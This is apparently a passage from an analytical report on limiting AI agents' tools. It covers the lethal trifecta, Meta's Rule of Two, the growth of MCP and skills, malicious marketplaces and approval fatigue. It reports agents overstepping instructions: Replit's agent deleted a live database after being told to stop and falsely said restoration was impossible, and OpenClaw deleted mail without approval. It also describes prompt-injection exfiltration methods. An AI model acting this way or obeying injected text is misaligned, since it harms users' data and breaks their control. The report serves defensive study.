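AISI's experience shows that new models can turn a tolerable risk into a bad one even when the tools stay the same. The same connection that had seemed acceptable with earlier models led to unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These results support rechecking an agent's tools with each new model, although the runs were not a controlled comparison because the faulty instructions affected only some of them.

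*AgentDojo* reports that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time against Command R+, which completed a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and 48% of the time against GPT-4o, which completed 69%. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o, but only 11% of attacks on it succeeded. Removing the tool an attack needs should therefore prevent more harm with a stronger model, unless the model finds another way to do the same thing.

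None of the experiments with filters tested that condition properly. Iyer and Babu's obedient program picks from the tools it is given and never tries a second way to send an email. It is the worst case for obedience but has no ingenuity, so their argument that any real model could only do better may not hold for models that find workarounds. In the earlier example of the assistant without a delete tool, removing the tool was worthwhile only if the assistant found another route in fewer than 5% of cases. Of the numbers in that example, the share of cases in which it finds one is the most likely to rise as models improve. A direct test would give models of different abilities the same remaining tools, ask for something that normally requires the missing one, and count how often each model managed it anyway. *AgentAbstain* comes fairly close, since it includes tasks that the available tools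 can't accomplish.

### Three accidents in ordinary use

Tests with the safeguards off differ greatly from normal use, where accidents tend to be more mundane. Accident reports can't show how often accidents happen, because nobody reports the thousands of sessions in which an agent's ability to delete things was harmless or useful. But we can still ask which tool the builder could have left out to prevent each accident, and whether the user would have missed it.

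In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to stop making changes. This appears to be the deletion that Stix and colleagues recount. He restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

Without a password for the live database, Replit's agent could have made the same mistake and destroyed nothing of value. An agent that writes software has to be able to change a database, and sometimes to wipe one and start again, but it can do this on a copy filled with test data. Someone would then have to apply the finished changes to the live database, an extra step but a common one in professional software teams. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate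 development databases from live ones, so Replit evidently thought its product could still do its job under that limit.

The second accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting her mail. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She explained that the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process.

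Making suggestions only requires reading, so an agent with read-only access to the mailbox could have done everything she had asked for at that point. After approving the list, though, she would have had to carry it out herself. A tool that could archive but not delete would have spared her most of that work, and any mistakes would have been easy to undo. Since OpenClaw can also run commands on its owner's computer, the safest way to set either limit would have been to give it a login that can't delete mail.

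In both cases the agent had a power it didn't need for its current task. Such accidents make withholding look better than it is, because in others the harmful tool is the one the user needs. If an agent built to pay invoices pays a forged one, its builder can't remove the payment tool, because the agent can't do its job without it. The builder can do little more to limit the agent than cap each payment or restrict payments to approved suppliers.

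The unwanted Operator purchase that Stix and colleagues recount is an easier case. Operator didn't need to be able to pay in order to find the cheapest option, so withholding that ability would not have hindered the task. But Operator could buy through its browser, which could reach a shop where the user had an account and a way to pay, so there was no separate purchasing tool to remove. Logging out of the shop would have prevented the purchase, but it would also have hidden any prices that the shop shows only to members.

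## How do harmless tools combine into a dangerous ability?

A builder who tests each tool separately learns what an agent can do with that tool alone. But agents routinely feed the result of one tool into the next, which is much of the reason people want agents. Approving tools individually therefore doesn't limit what an agent can do with them in combination.

### Reachable effects

Let R(T) be the set of effects that an agent can bring about with the set of tools T. To work it out, start with the effects that each tool can produce by itself. Then add every effect whose ingredients are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. For any two sets of tools A and B,

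R(A ∪ B) ⊇ R(A) ∪ R(B)

An agent with two sets of tools, A and B, can do everything it could do with either set, and possibly more. Suppose A contains only a tool that reads the user's mail, and B only a tool that sends messages. With A alone, the agent can read last month's contracts but can't pass them on, and with B alone, it can write to anyone but knows nothing confidential. With both, it can send the contracts to a stranger.

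Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with two harmless abilities and a forbidden result that requires both. The proof takes a few lines, and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Still, it means that no amount of care in testing tools separately can guarantee that they are safe together. In the same model, removing a tool never makes a new effect reachable. (It can still make harm more likely, if the agent turns to a less closely supervised tool that it already had.)

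Forbidding all combinations would make agents much less useful. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

### The lethal trifecta

Suppose the builder of the office assistant adds a tool for sending mail. Reading the user's private mail is the assistant's job, reading web pages is often necessary, and sending mail saves the user time. Each ability is acceptable on its own, but together they let an attacker steal the contracts by putting a prompt injection on a web page.

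*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination, which consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison advises against giving one agent all three, but allows any two. Language models can't reliably tell whether an instruction came from their user or from a web page, and Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards.

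The post lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which this kind of attack affected a real product, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by removing the third ingredient, a route by which data could leave. Users who connect tools from several sources have no company to do this for them.

A single tool can supply more than one of the three ingredients. A mail reader supplies two, because a mailbox holds private data and anyone can send mail to it. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three, because it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes.

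### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, but a stranger's instructions could also make an agent delete files or cancel a booking. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
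- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent may also switch from one pair to another within a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses its means of communication before opening them.

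Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent much like the office assistant. The table lists Meta's three solutions and what the user would probably lose with each.

| What the agent gives up | Meta's solution | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It processes mail only from trusted senders | It ignores new contacts, and a friend's hacked account can still mislead it |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment | It can't manage a real inbox |
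| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has to maintain a list or read the drafts |

Only the last of these would suit most people who want help with their mail.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison called the rule the best practical advice available. One reason was a new test in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of attacks.

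However, Willison soon found a gap in the rule. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it took untrustworthy input and could change things but had no sensitive access, and Willison objected that such an agent could still do harm. One of the people who wrote the rule replied that "sensitive access" covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only unimportant things, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

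This reply closes the gap but makes the rule much stricter. A tool that can change a live database now counts both as sensitive access and as the ability to change something. An agent with that tool therefore has two properties and can't read anything from strangers without supervision. Critics pointed out that many useful agents need all three properties, and that people who must approve everything may stop reading what they approve. Meta partly concedes both points. It warns that users may confirm requests blindly, and it expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background.

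Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent deleted a live database without instructions from a stranger, and the rule would have allowed it the access it needed to do so.

### Read-only tools that send data

The original office assistant can send information out by fetching web pages, even though it has no sending tool and so seems to comply with both rules. Fetching a page sends a request containing the page's address to somebody's server. If the model is free to compose the address, it can include private information, which the server's owner can then read. The assistant therefore has the whole trifecta.

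Willison warns that any tool that makes a web request can leak data in this way, even if it only loads an image. A link in the assistant's answer can do the same when the user clicks it, so data can also leak through the chat window, although no one lists it as a tool.

The label "read-only" means that a tool changes nothing, but information may still leave through it. The harness Iyer and Babu built would treat both the mail reader and the web fetcher as harmless. They acknowledge that their risk levels miss tools that are dangerous only in combination.

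A builder can keep the web fetcher but restrict the addresses it accepts. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses from trusted sources, and none that the agent has composed. The office assistant could likewise open only addresses that the user typed or a trusted search service returned. It could no longer follow a link in a newsletter, which is a real but probably tolerable loss.

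### Counting the combinations

Suppose an agent has five tools that read private data, five that take in untrusted content and three that send data out. The number of ways to assemble the trifecta is

5 × 5 × 3 = 75

One more outward tool raises the number of dangerous triples from 75 to 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. A reviewer who looks only at the new tool does one review and may miss the 25 dangerous triples it adds, because the tool may be harmless by itself. If every group instead doubles from its original size, the number of reviews doubles, but the number of triples rises eightfold, from 75 to 600.

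If the trifecta is the only concern, a reviewer doesn't have to examine all 75 triples. They can label each of the 13 tools with the ingredients it supplies and refuse to let any agent have all three ingredients. Withholding just the three outward tools eliminates every triple. This is a good reason to review tools by the part they could play in an attack rather than by whether they seem harmless.

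However, the labels may be wrong, as the web fetcher shows. Some dangers also depend on details that a few labels can't capture, such as whether one tool can write to a folder from which another runs programs. Spera's model includes a quick way to check whether a set of tools can produce a forbidden effect, but someone first has to compile a complete list of which abilities combine to produce which others, and that list will go out of date as tools change.

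Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set is a minimal dangerous one, meaning that removing any single member makes it safe. This seems wrong, because one can run the quick check on the whole set and then once more with each member left out. Listing all the minimal dangerous sets, however, can take impractically long, since their number can grow exponentially.

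### One tool that replaces many

A general-purpose tool can undo many omissions at once. Suppose the builder withholds all three outward tools, which leaves 5 × 5 × 0 = 0 triples, and then adds a browser that is logged in to the user's accounts. The browser can read private pages, open strangers' pages and submit forms, so it belongs to all three groups. The number of triples is now

6 × 6 × 1 = 36

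In one of these, the browser alone fills all three roles. The agent has no mail tool, but it can open the user's webmail and send a message from there. A command line may work just as well if the computer has a network connection and the agent can find a login. In general, withholding a tool M achieves nothing if R(M) is contained in R(T), where T is the set of remaining tools.

Willison describes a demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

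General-purpose access is also common in skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half contained evidence that they could use a command line, which the researchers note also provides most of the other abilities they counted. They found the complete trifecta in 628 individual skills. These figures describe what the skills could do, and the researchers observed no leaks.

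A skill has only the access of the agent that loads it, so a skill that relies on a command line can't use one unless the harness provides it. Skills therefore pose less risk in an agent with few tools than in one with a command line.

### Combinations across servers

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the three ingredients are among 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, the researchers ran the relevant ones with planted test data, and three reviewers checked the results. They confirmed 487 tools that take in outside content, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out, which gives about 38 million possible combinations of one tool from each group.

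Only two of the 1,360 servers each supplied all three ingredients of the trifecta. A reviewer who checked the servers one at a time for the trifecta would approve the other 1,358, but a user could still assemble it by connecting two or three of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these combinations ten times each in the programming tool Cursor, with human approval turned off. Nine leaked the planted data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The last tool in the tenth combination could publish little more than the name of a folder in a music collection. So not every triple is dangerous in practice, and most of the 38 million probably join tools that nobody would use together.

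The attacks' success also depended on the model. In a further test of one combination with seven named or default models, every attack failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded most of the time. But the researchers used only three fixed wordings, and attackers who adapt to a model's defences usually do better.

### Can automatic checking keep up?

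The largest automatic search so far looks for dangerous combinations of tools within single servers. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a system that finds the code behind each tool and summarises what the tool takes in and what it affects. A language model then judges, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply input to the second or enable it. Fixed rules discard implausible chains, and the model drafts a test for each remaining chain.

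The system examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved a combination of tools. The researchers checked a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 combinations reported there. They could not reproduce any of the 19 harmful effects using only the last tool in the chain. Three existing scanners found none of these combinations because they examine tools one at a time.

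The system's reports are usually right, but nobody knows how many combinations it misses. When Zha and colleagues turned off its filters, they confirmed 27 combinations on the same 100 servers, so the normal version had missed at least eight. The unfiltered version reported 96 combinations in total, so it also produced far more false alarms than the normal version.

Speed is a problem only at the largest scale. One machine can match about 8,560 tools a day to their code, while Stein's catalogue grew by fewer than 400 a day on average. Judging pairs takes much longer because their number grows with the square of the number of tools. At the reported 0.44 seconds and $0.00041 per pair, checking an agent's 50 tools would take about 18 minutes and cost about one dollar. Checking all 90,200 tools against one another would take the same machine about 113 years and cost $3.3 million. It therefore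 makes more sense to check only the tools a particular agent has, and to repeat the check whenever they change. The system can't yet do this when the tools come from different servers, a limitation Zha and colleagues leave to future work.

People's time limits this checking more than computing power does. Zhao and colleagues needed 214 hours to check their 12,230 tools manually, about a minute for each. Running the tools and watching what happens still requires judgement, because a tool may not use all its abilities in a test. Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues studied could use a command line, but only about one in twelve did so during its test run. Scanners also miss deliberately harmful skills. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside scanner flagged 50 of 91. An automatic warning is a good reason to withhold a tool, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a set of tools is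 safe.

Even after researchers confirm that a combination of tools is dangerous, getting it fixed can be hard. Zha and colleagues found that a popular browser server's tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files could together send a private file to a stranger's website. The server's developers first replied that this was outside the project's security scope, then changed how uploads worked about two weeks later. One project was responsible for all three tools, but when tools come from different projects, each developer can truthfully reply that their own tool works as intended.

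## How do open plugin and tool ecosystems undo the limits?

If an agent's tools never changed, its builder could check them for dangerous combinations once, before release. But anyone can now publish a tool that works with most of the leading agents, and many products let users add such tools from a settings page. This openness developed over about three years, and the companies that created it warned of the dangers at nearly every step.

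### From chatbot to open market

ChatGPT had no tools when OpenAI introduced it in November 2022. The limitations OpenAI (2022) listed, such as made-up answers, wordiness and oversensitivity to phrasing, were all problems with what the model wrote.

In *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023), OpenAI announced the first plugins and said users had been asking for them since ChatGPT launched. Expedia, Instacart, Slack and other companies supplied plugins that connected ChatGPT to their services. OpenAI also reported its testers' finding that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received.

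OpenAI limited the two plugins it ran itself. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said would reduce some risks without eliminating them. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox with no internet connection, a restriction OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". At first, only people from a waiting list could use plugins. The Center for AI Safety still warned, in the first issue of its AI Safety Newsletter, that connecting language models to the internet created new risks. By 2025, OpenAI's Operator could submit forms, which the browser plugin had not been able to do.

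OpenAI had designed plugins for its own models. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a standard that any company could use, so that developers would not need to write a separate connection for every data source. If ten assistants each needed their own connection to 1,000 services, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service needs to add support only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. A tool written for one company's assistant then also works in its rivals' assistants, whether or not those rivals would have built it.

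Competitors adopted the protocol quickly. VentureBeat's *The open source Model Context Protocol was just updated* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft announced support on the same day in March 2025, and that Microsoft released an MCP server for controlling a web browser. That December, Anthropic donated the protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that there were more than 10,000 active public servers by then. Anthropic's own directory for Claude listed just over 75 connectors.

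ChatGPT also acquired two ways to add tools. The first is through apps that OpenAI reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced in October that outside developers could build apps for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced in December a public directory of reviewed apps. The second is developer mode, which lets users connect ChatGPT to remote MCP servers of their choice through a page called Plugins. InfoQ (2025) reported that ChatGPT could use developer mode to update a company's task lists or write to its databases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes it as "powerful but dangerous" and meant for developers, but it is available on ordinary paid accounts.

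Skills, the folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, spread even faster. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and made the format an open standard on 18 December. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*, Microsoft and the makers of several coding agents, including Cursor, had already adopted it. Willison noted that OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation by 20 December.

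In all these cases a company still decided what its product would accept, but with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, the user decides. According to the announcement of its present name, OpenClaw was a weekend project that gained over 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, in two months. Willison reports that it had 196,000 within three months of its first published code. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 similar projects, including one for Android phones and several for tiny, cheap computers. A user who finds one of these agents too restrictive can pick another or edit the code.

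Physical devices were harder to connect, mostly because each kind had its own programming interface. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, from August 2026, describes a shared way for agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other laboratory and factory equipment. The standard cuts the work of connecting devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and agents can use it through MCP. Only selected laboratories and manufacturers have access so far, but Anthropic plans to make it open source. Connecting a robotic arm was so much trouble that many builders have never had to decide whether to withhold one, but they will have to if the standard succeeds.

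### What the AI Security Institute counted

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence of how agents' abilities grew over this period. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates, unstarred projects and entries that weren't servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two large software libraries.

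The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools make up only 36% of the catalogue but about 65% of downloads. Among servers published by registered companies, the action share rose from 21% to 71%.

This rise came first from narrow tools for particular programs and later from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act.

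The study measures downloads of servers, not calls to their tools. An installation counts once whether the agent uses the server a thousand times or never, and a coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine each day may download the same server every time. Connectors that run on a company's own computers, like those built into Claude's website, don't appear in the data. Stein also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for writing, and everybody only reads, the study still records nine action uses for each perception use.

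The 65% therefore describes the abilities people install better than the ones they exercise. For judging what limits remain, the installed abilities are arguably the right thing to count, because an agent can misuse a tool that its owner forgot about. (The institute's blog post by Stein gives 24% instead of 27% as the starting share of action tools, perhaps because it used a slightly different version of the data. The trend is the same.)

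Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped write the servers, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes during a project's first month. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A single sign was enough to count a server, so the help may sometimes have been slight, but the method also misses AI use that left no trace. Either way, programming time is becoming a much weaker limit on the number of tools.

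### Why other surveys give different totals

Two other surveys produced very different numbers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected entries from six marketplaces over 14 days. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covered 17 marketplaces and extracted tools from the source code.

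| Survey | Starting entries | Projects kept | Tools found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 17,630 | 8,401 | Not counted |
| Stein | 73,338 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Tang and colleagues | 414,733 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

Some of the difference is real growth between the survey dates, but much of it comes from what each survey counted. Guo and colleagues removed more than half of the entries because they were placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code. This left 8,060 servers and 341 clients, the programs that connect to servers. After discarding invalid entries, Tang and colleagues found that each remaining project had about three marketplace listings on average.

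Tang and colleagues report 7.5 times as many tools as Stein, mostly because they extracted tools from 5.7 times as many projects. They could analyse only seven programming languages, which limited them to 110,482 projects. They also found about 12 tools per project, compared with Stein's nine. Stein included only tools mentioned in a project's public description and skipped projects without a star. Tang and colleagues drew on several Chinese marketplaces, one of which supplied about 135,000 listings.

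Tang and colleagues sorted their million tools into 58,915 groups that do the same job, and 98.5% of the tools had at least one alternative. Eighteen of them, for example, send email through Gmail, so a marketplace that removes one does very little to keep agents from sending email. The 98.5% may be somewhat high, since only about 85% of the pairs in the same group turned out to be comparable. Nearly a quarter of the groups contain a single tool, and removing that tool would keep agents from doing its job, at least until somebody wrote another.

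### What users install

The simplest way for a user to restore a withheld ability is to install it. In a harmless example from Stein, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on 5 December 2024, within weeks of the protocol's launch. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Anthropic's desktop program had accepted outside servers since the protocol's launch, so people could have Claude manage their calendars without waiting for Anthropic to add its own tool.

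Users may also install malicious tools without knowing it. On 1 February 2026, the company Koi Security disclosed a campaign to fill ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, with malicious ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators soon traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Many had names similar to those of popular skills, and the attackers had inflated their ratings. The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data, among other things. The attackers needed only a single file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

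It is hard to say how common malicious skills are. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's estimate of over 800, about 20% of the marketplace at the time. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. The share probably fell because the marketplace grew and removed the worst skills, but the two figures come from different methods. Automatic scanning by marketplaces misses many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries, 262 of them in three registries that claim to run security checks.

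A skill has only the access of the agent that loads it. These skills could do so much damage because OpenClaw often has access to its owner's files and can run commands. An open marketplace is therefore most dangerous for agents whose builders restricted their access the least.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool can change after it has been reviewed. In ChatGPT's developer mode, refreshing an app brings in whatever new tools, descriptions and instructions its server now offers. ChatGPT asks for confirmation by default before it uses a tool that changes something, but it relies on labels from the server to identify read-only tools. It treats unlabelled tools as able to write, but a writing tool wrongly labelled as read-only would presumably run without confirmation.

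*MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a malicious skill, among 703 collected from ClawHub, that seemed to help set up new projects. After a single use, every later agent session fetched and ran code that the attacker controlled, even if the user never used the skill again. A careful reviewer who spotted the instruction to fetch outside code still couldn't have known what that code would do a month later.

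Most changes are innocent, like the update that let Claude's Gmail connector send mail. Nobody seems to know how often tools gain abilities through updates, and Stein's catalogue can't show it because it records each server only once. A builder can refuse updates, but then the tool misses security fixes. Many tools get no fixes anyway. Guo and colleagues found that only 41% of servers had been updated in the previous 90 days and that 22% had gone more than a year without an update, which is puzzling because the protocol was only about a year old.

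A tool can also change without its developer editing it, because most tools rely on code that other people wrote. A tool that converts documents may use one library to read PDF files, and that library may use several more. Whoever installs the tool installs all of them. Guo and colleagues found that most MCP servers written in Java depend on the Spring framework, so a single flaw in Spring could affect many tools at once. However, more people look for flaws in a popular library than in an obscure one.

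*SKILLLITE* recounts the nearest documented case, which CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, described in June 2026. A skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked both developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps. An agent that couldn't install software could not have followed those steps. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to install skills only from sources they trust, and to examine the code that any other skill depends on. This is good advice, but few users without programming experience could examine that code.

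### Tools that agents write

Agents that can write and run code can make their own tools. In one case Anthropic described from testing its hardware standard, Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera how the beam moved, and repeated this until it had learned the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that returns a laser to the exact frequency it needs and succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help.

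In both cases people wanted the agent to do this, and the new tool gave it no new access. Claude's program could only combine commands that the laser already accepted. An agent can restore a withheld ability by writing a tool only if the builder left it the means, such as a command line with a network connection and a usable password.

But a program can carry out steps faster than a model can reason about them, and without the model considering each one. Someone who used to approve each adjustment of the laser now sees only one command. Limits that depended on the agent being slow or on a person watching every step stop working. Limits in the laser's control software still apply, because the program has to send its commands through that software, as the model did. The hardware standard provides for such limits and for describing them to the agent.

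Anthropic has encouraged the use of agents to write tools. In its 2024 announcement of MCP, it recommended Claude for building servers quickly, and in its article on skills, it said it hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Stein points out that a catalogue of public tools would become useless for monitoring if agents made the tools they needed for each task. Nobody would publish those tools, so outsiders couldn't count or inspect them.

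### Asking a better-equipped agent

An agent without a tool might ask another agent that has one. Suppose the office assistant can't send mail but can leave messages for a colleague's agent, which can. If the assistant asks that agent to tell Maria about the meeting, the mail goes out anyway. Using the earlier notation, let *T*₁ be the assistant's tools and *T*₂ the other agent's. If the other agent does whatever the assistant asks, the assistant's reachable effects grow from R(*T*₁) to

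R(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂)

The second agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It has its own authority to send mail, and the request doesn't indicate that someone deliberately withheld that authority from the assistant. The assistant's builder can prevent this by giving the assistant no way to contact other agents, or by attaching the assistant's limits to each request.

There is little evidence that agents get round a missing tool by asking a better-equipped agent for help. Stein's classification has a category for tools that let agents work with one another, including other people's agents, so the means exist. Li and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a site where OpenClaw-style agents exchange tutorials and practical knowledge. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, agents left messages that later agents found and used. None of these cases shows an agent using another to make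 up for a missing tool. In the clearest example of delegation so far, a human TaskRabbit worker solved a puzzle for GPT-4.

### The case for openness

A closed market would make limits easier to keep, because one company could decide which tools its assistant accepted. It would also let that company favour its own services and make it expensive for customers to leave. In Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool says the company wants scientists to avoid being locked in to one vendor. Anthropic has an interest in this, since a common standard makes it easier to sell Claude to laboratories, but it is fair to complain about laboratory equipment that works only with its maker's software.

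Competition can also produce safer agents. The OpenClaw-like projects that Li and colleagues list include one that runs inside a sandbox and another that encrypts its stored data. Users uneasy about OpenClaw can switch to one of these, and a shared tool standard makes switching easier. However, people who want fewer restrictions can switch too, and OpenClaw's growth suggests that there are many of them.

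Openness allows outsiders to inspect tools. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins* describes how researchers examined the plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023 by reading their published specifications and trying them out. Koi Security took only days to expose the ClawHub campaign. Of the 627 malicious skills that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in April 2026, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records by 15 July, and the marketplace had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. Inspection probably contributed to this. But it usually happens after people have installed the tool, and it works poorly for servers that run on somebody else's computer, where the code may differ from the published version.

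Governments can use the same openness to spot risks early. Stein found that the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and shared this kind of monitoring with Britain's financial authorities in a trial. If every company kept its tools private, regulators would have to ask each one for this information.

Open ecosystems are most useful to builders who want to limit an agent's access because they supply many narrow tools. Without a calendar tool, someone who wanted help with their calendar might give the agent a browser logged in to all their accounts. A tool that can only read the calendar can provide that help with far less access. Stein considers narrow tools easier to govern because their uses and risks are clear, whereas a browser may download either a necessary file or a malicious one. Companies often publish the tools for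 their own services, and these official servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study.

So far, people don't seem to be giving up broad tools for narrow ones, since the general-purpose share of downloads keeps rising. But a builder can use openly published tools without letting anyone add more to the agent. For example, the office assistant could use a calendar tool that a stranger wrote. The builder would have to check that version and prevent both the user and the model from adding other tools, though the user could still switch to OpenClaw.

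## Why do users and companies loosen limits they chose themselves?

Many agents come with settings that relax their limits, so a user who finds one too restrictive doesn't have to switch to OpenClaw. People often relax limits they once chose, or at least accepted, without deciding that the limits were wrong. They get tired of approving requests, or they grant a permission for one job and forget to revoke it.

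### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users do object when they have something worth reading, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them.

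Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This decline is due to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. The 13.6% figure may be too low for people at their real jobs, because the testers had little to lose on code that wasn't their own and Anthropic was about to replace human approval with an automatic check.

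An independent experiment had more encouraging results. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The results imply that people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreach. But they worked under good conditions that real agents rarely offer: they had few requests to read, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal.

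These rates change the earlier comparison between a supervised delete tool and a missing one. Of the ten harmful attempts a year, a reviewer who stops 60% lets four through, and one who stops 13.6% lets about 8.6 through, compared with 0.5 in the original comparison. With the second reviewer, removing the tool is worthwhile as long as the assistant finds another route in fewer than about 86% of cases, up from 5% originally.

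Letting people set rules in advance doesn't seem to help much. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. This group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who set no rules and were asked to approve every action.

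Software developers describe the same weariness. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed another 115. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence.

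Reading approval requests carefully isn't always enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that gave the user too little information contributed to 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

### Accidents that nobody sees

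Users notice at once when a limit blocks something useful, but usually nobody finds out when it prevents an accident. Everyday experience therefore makes limits look worse than they are.

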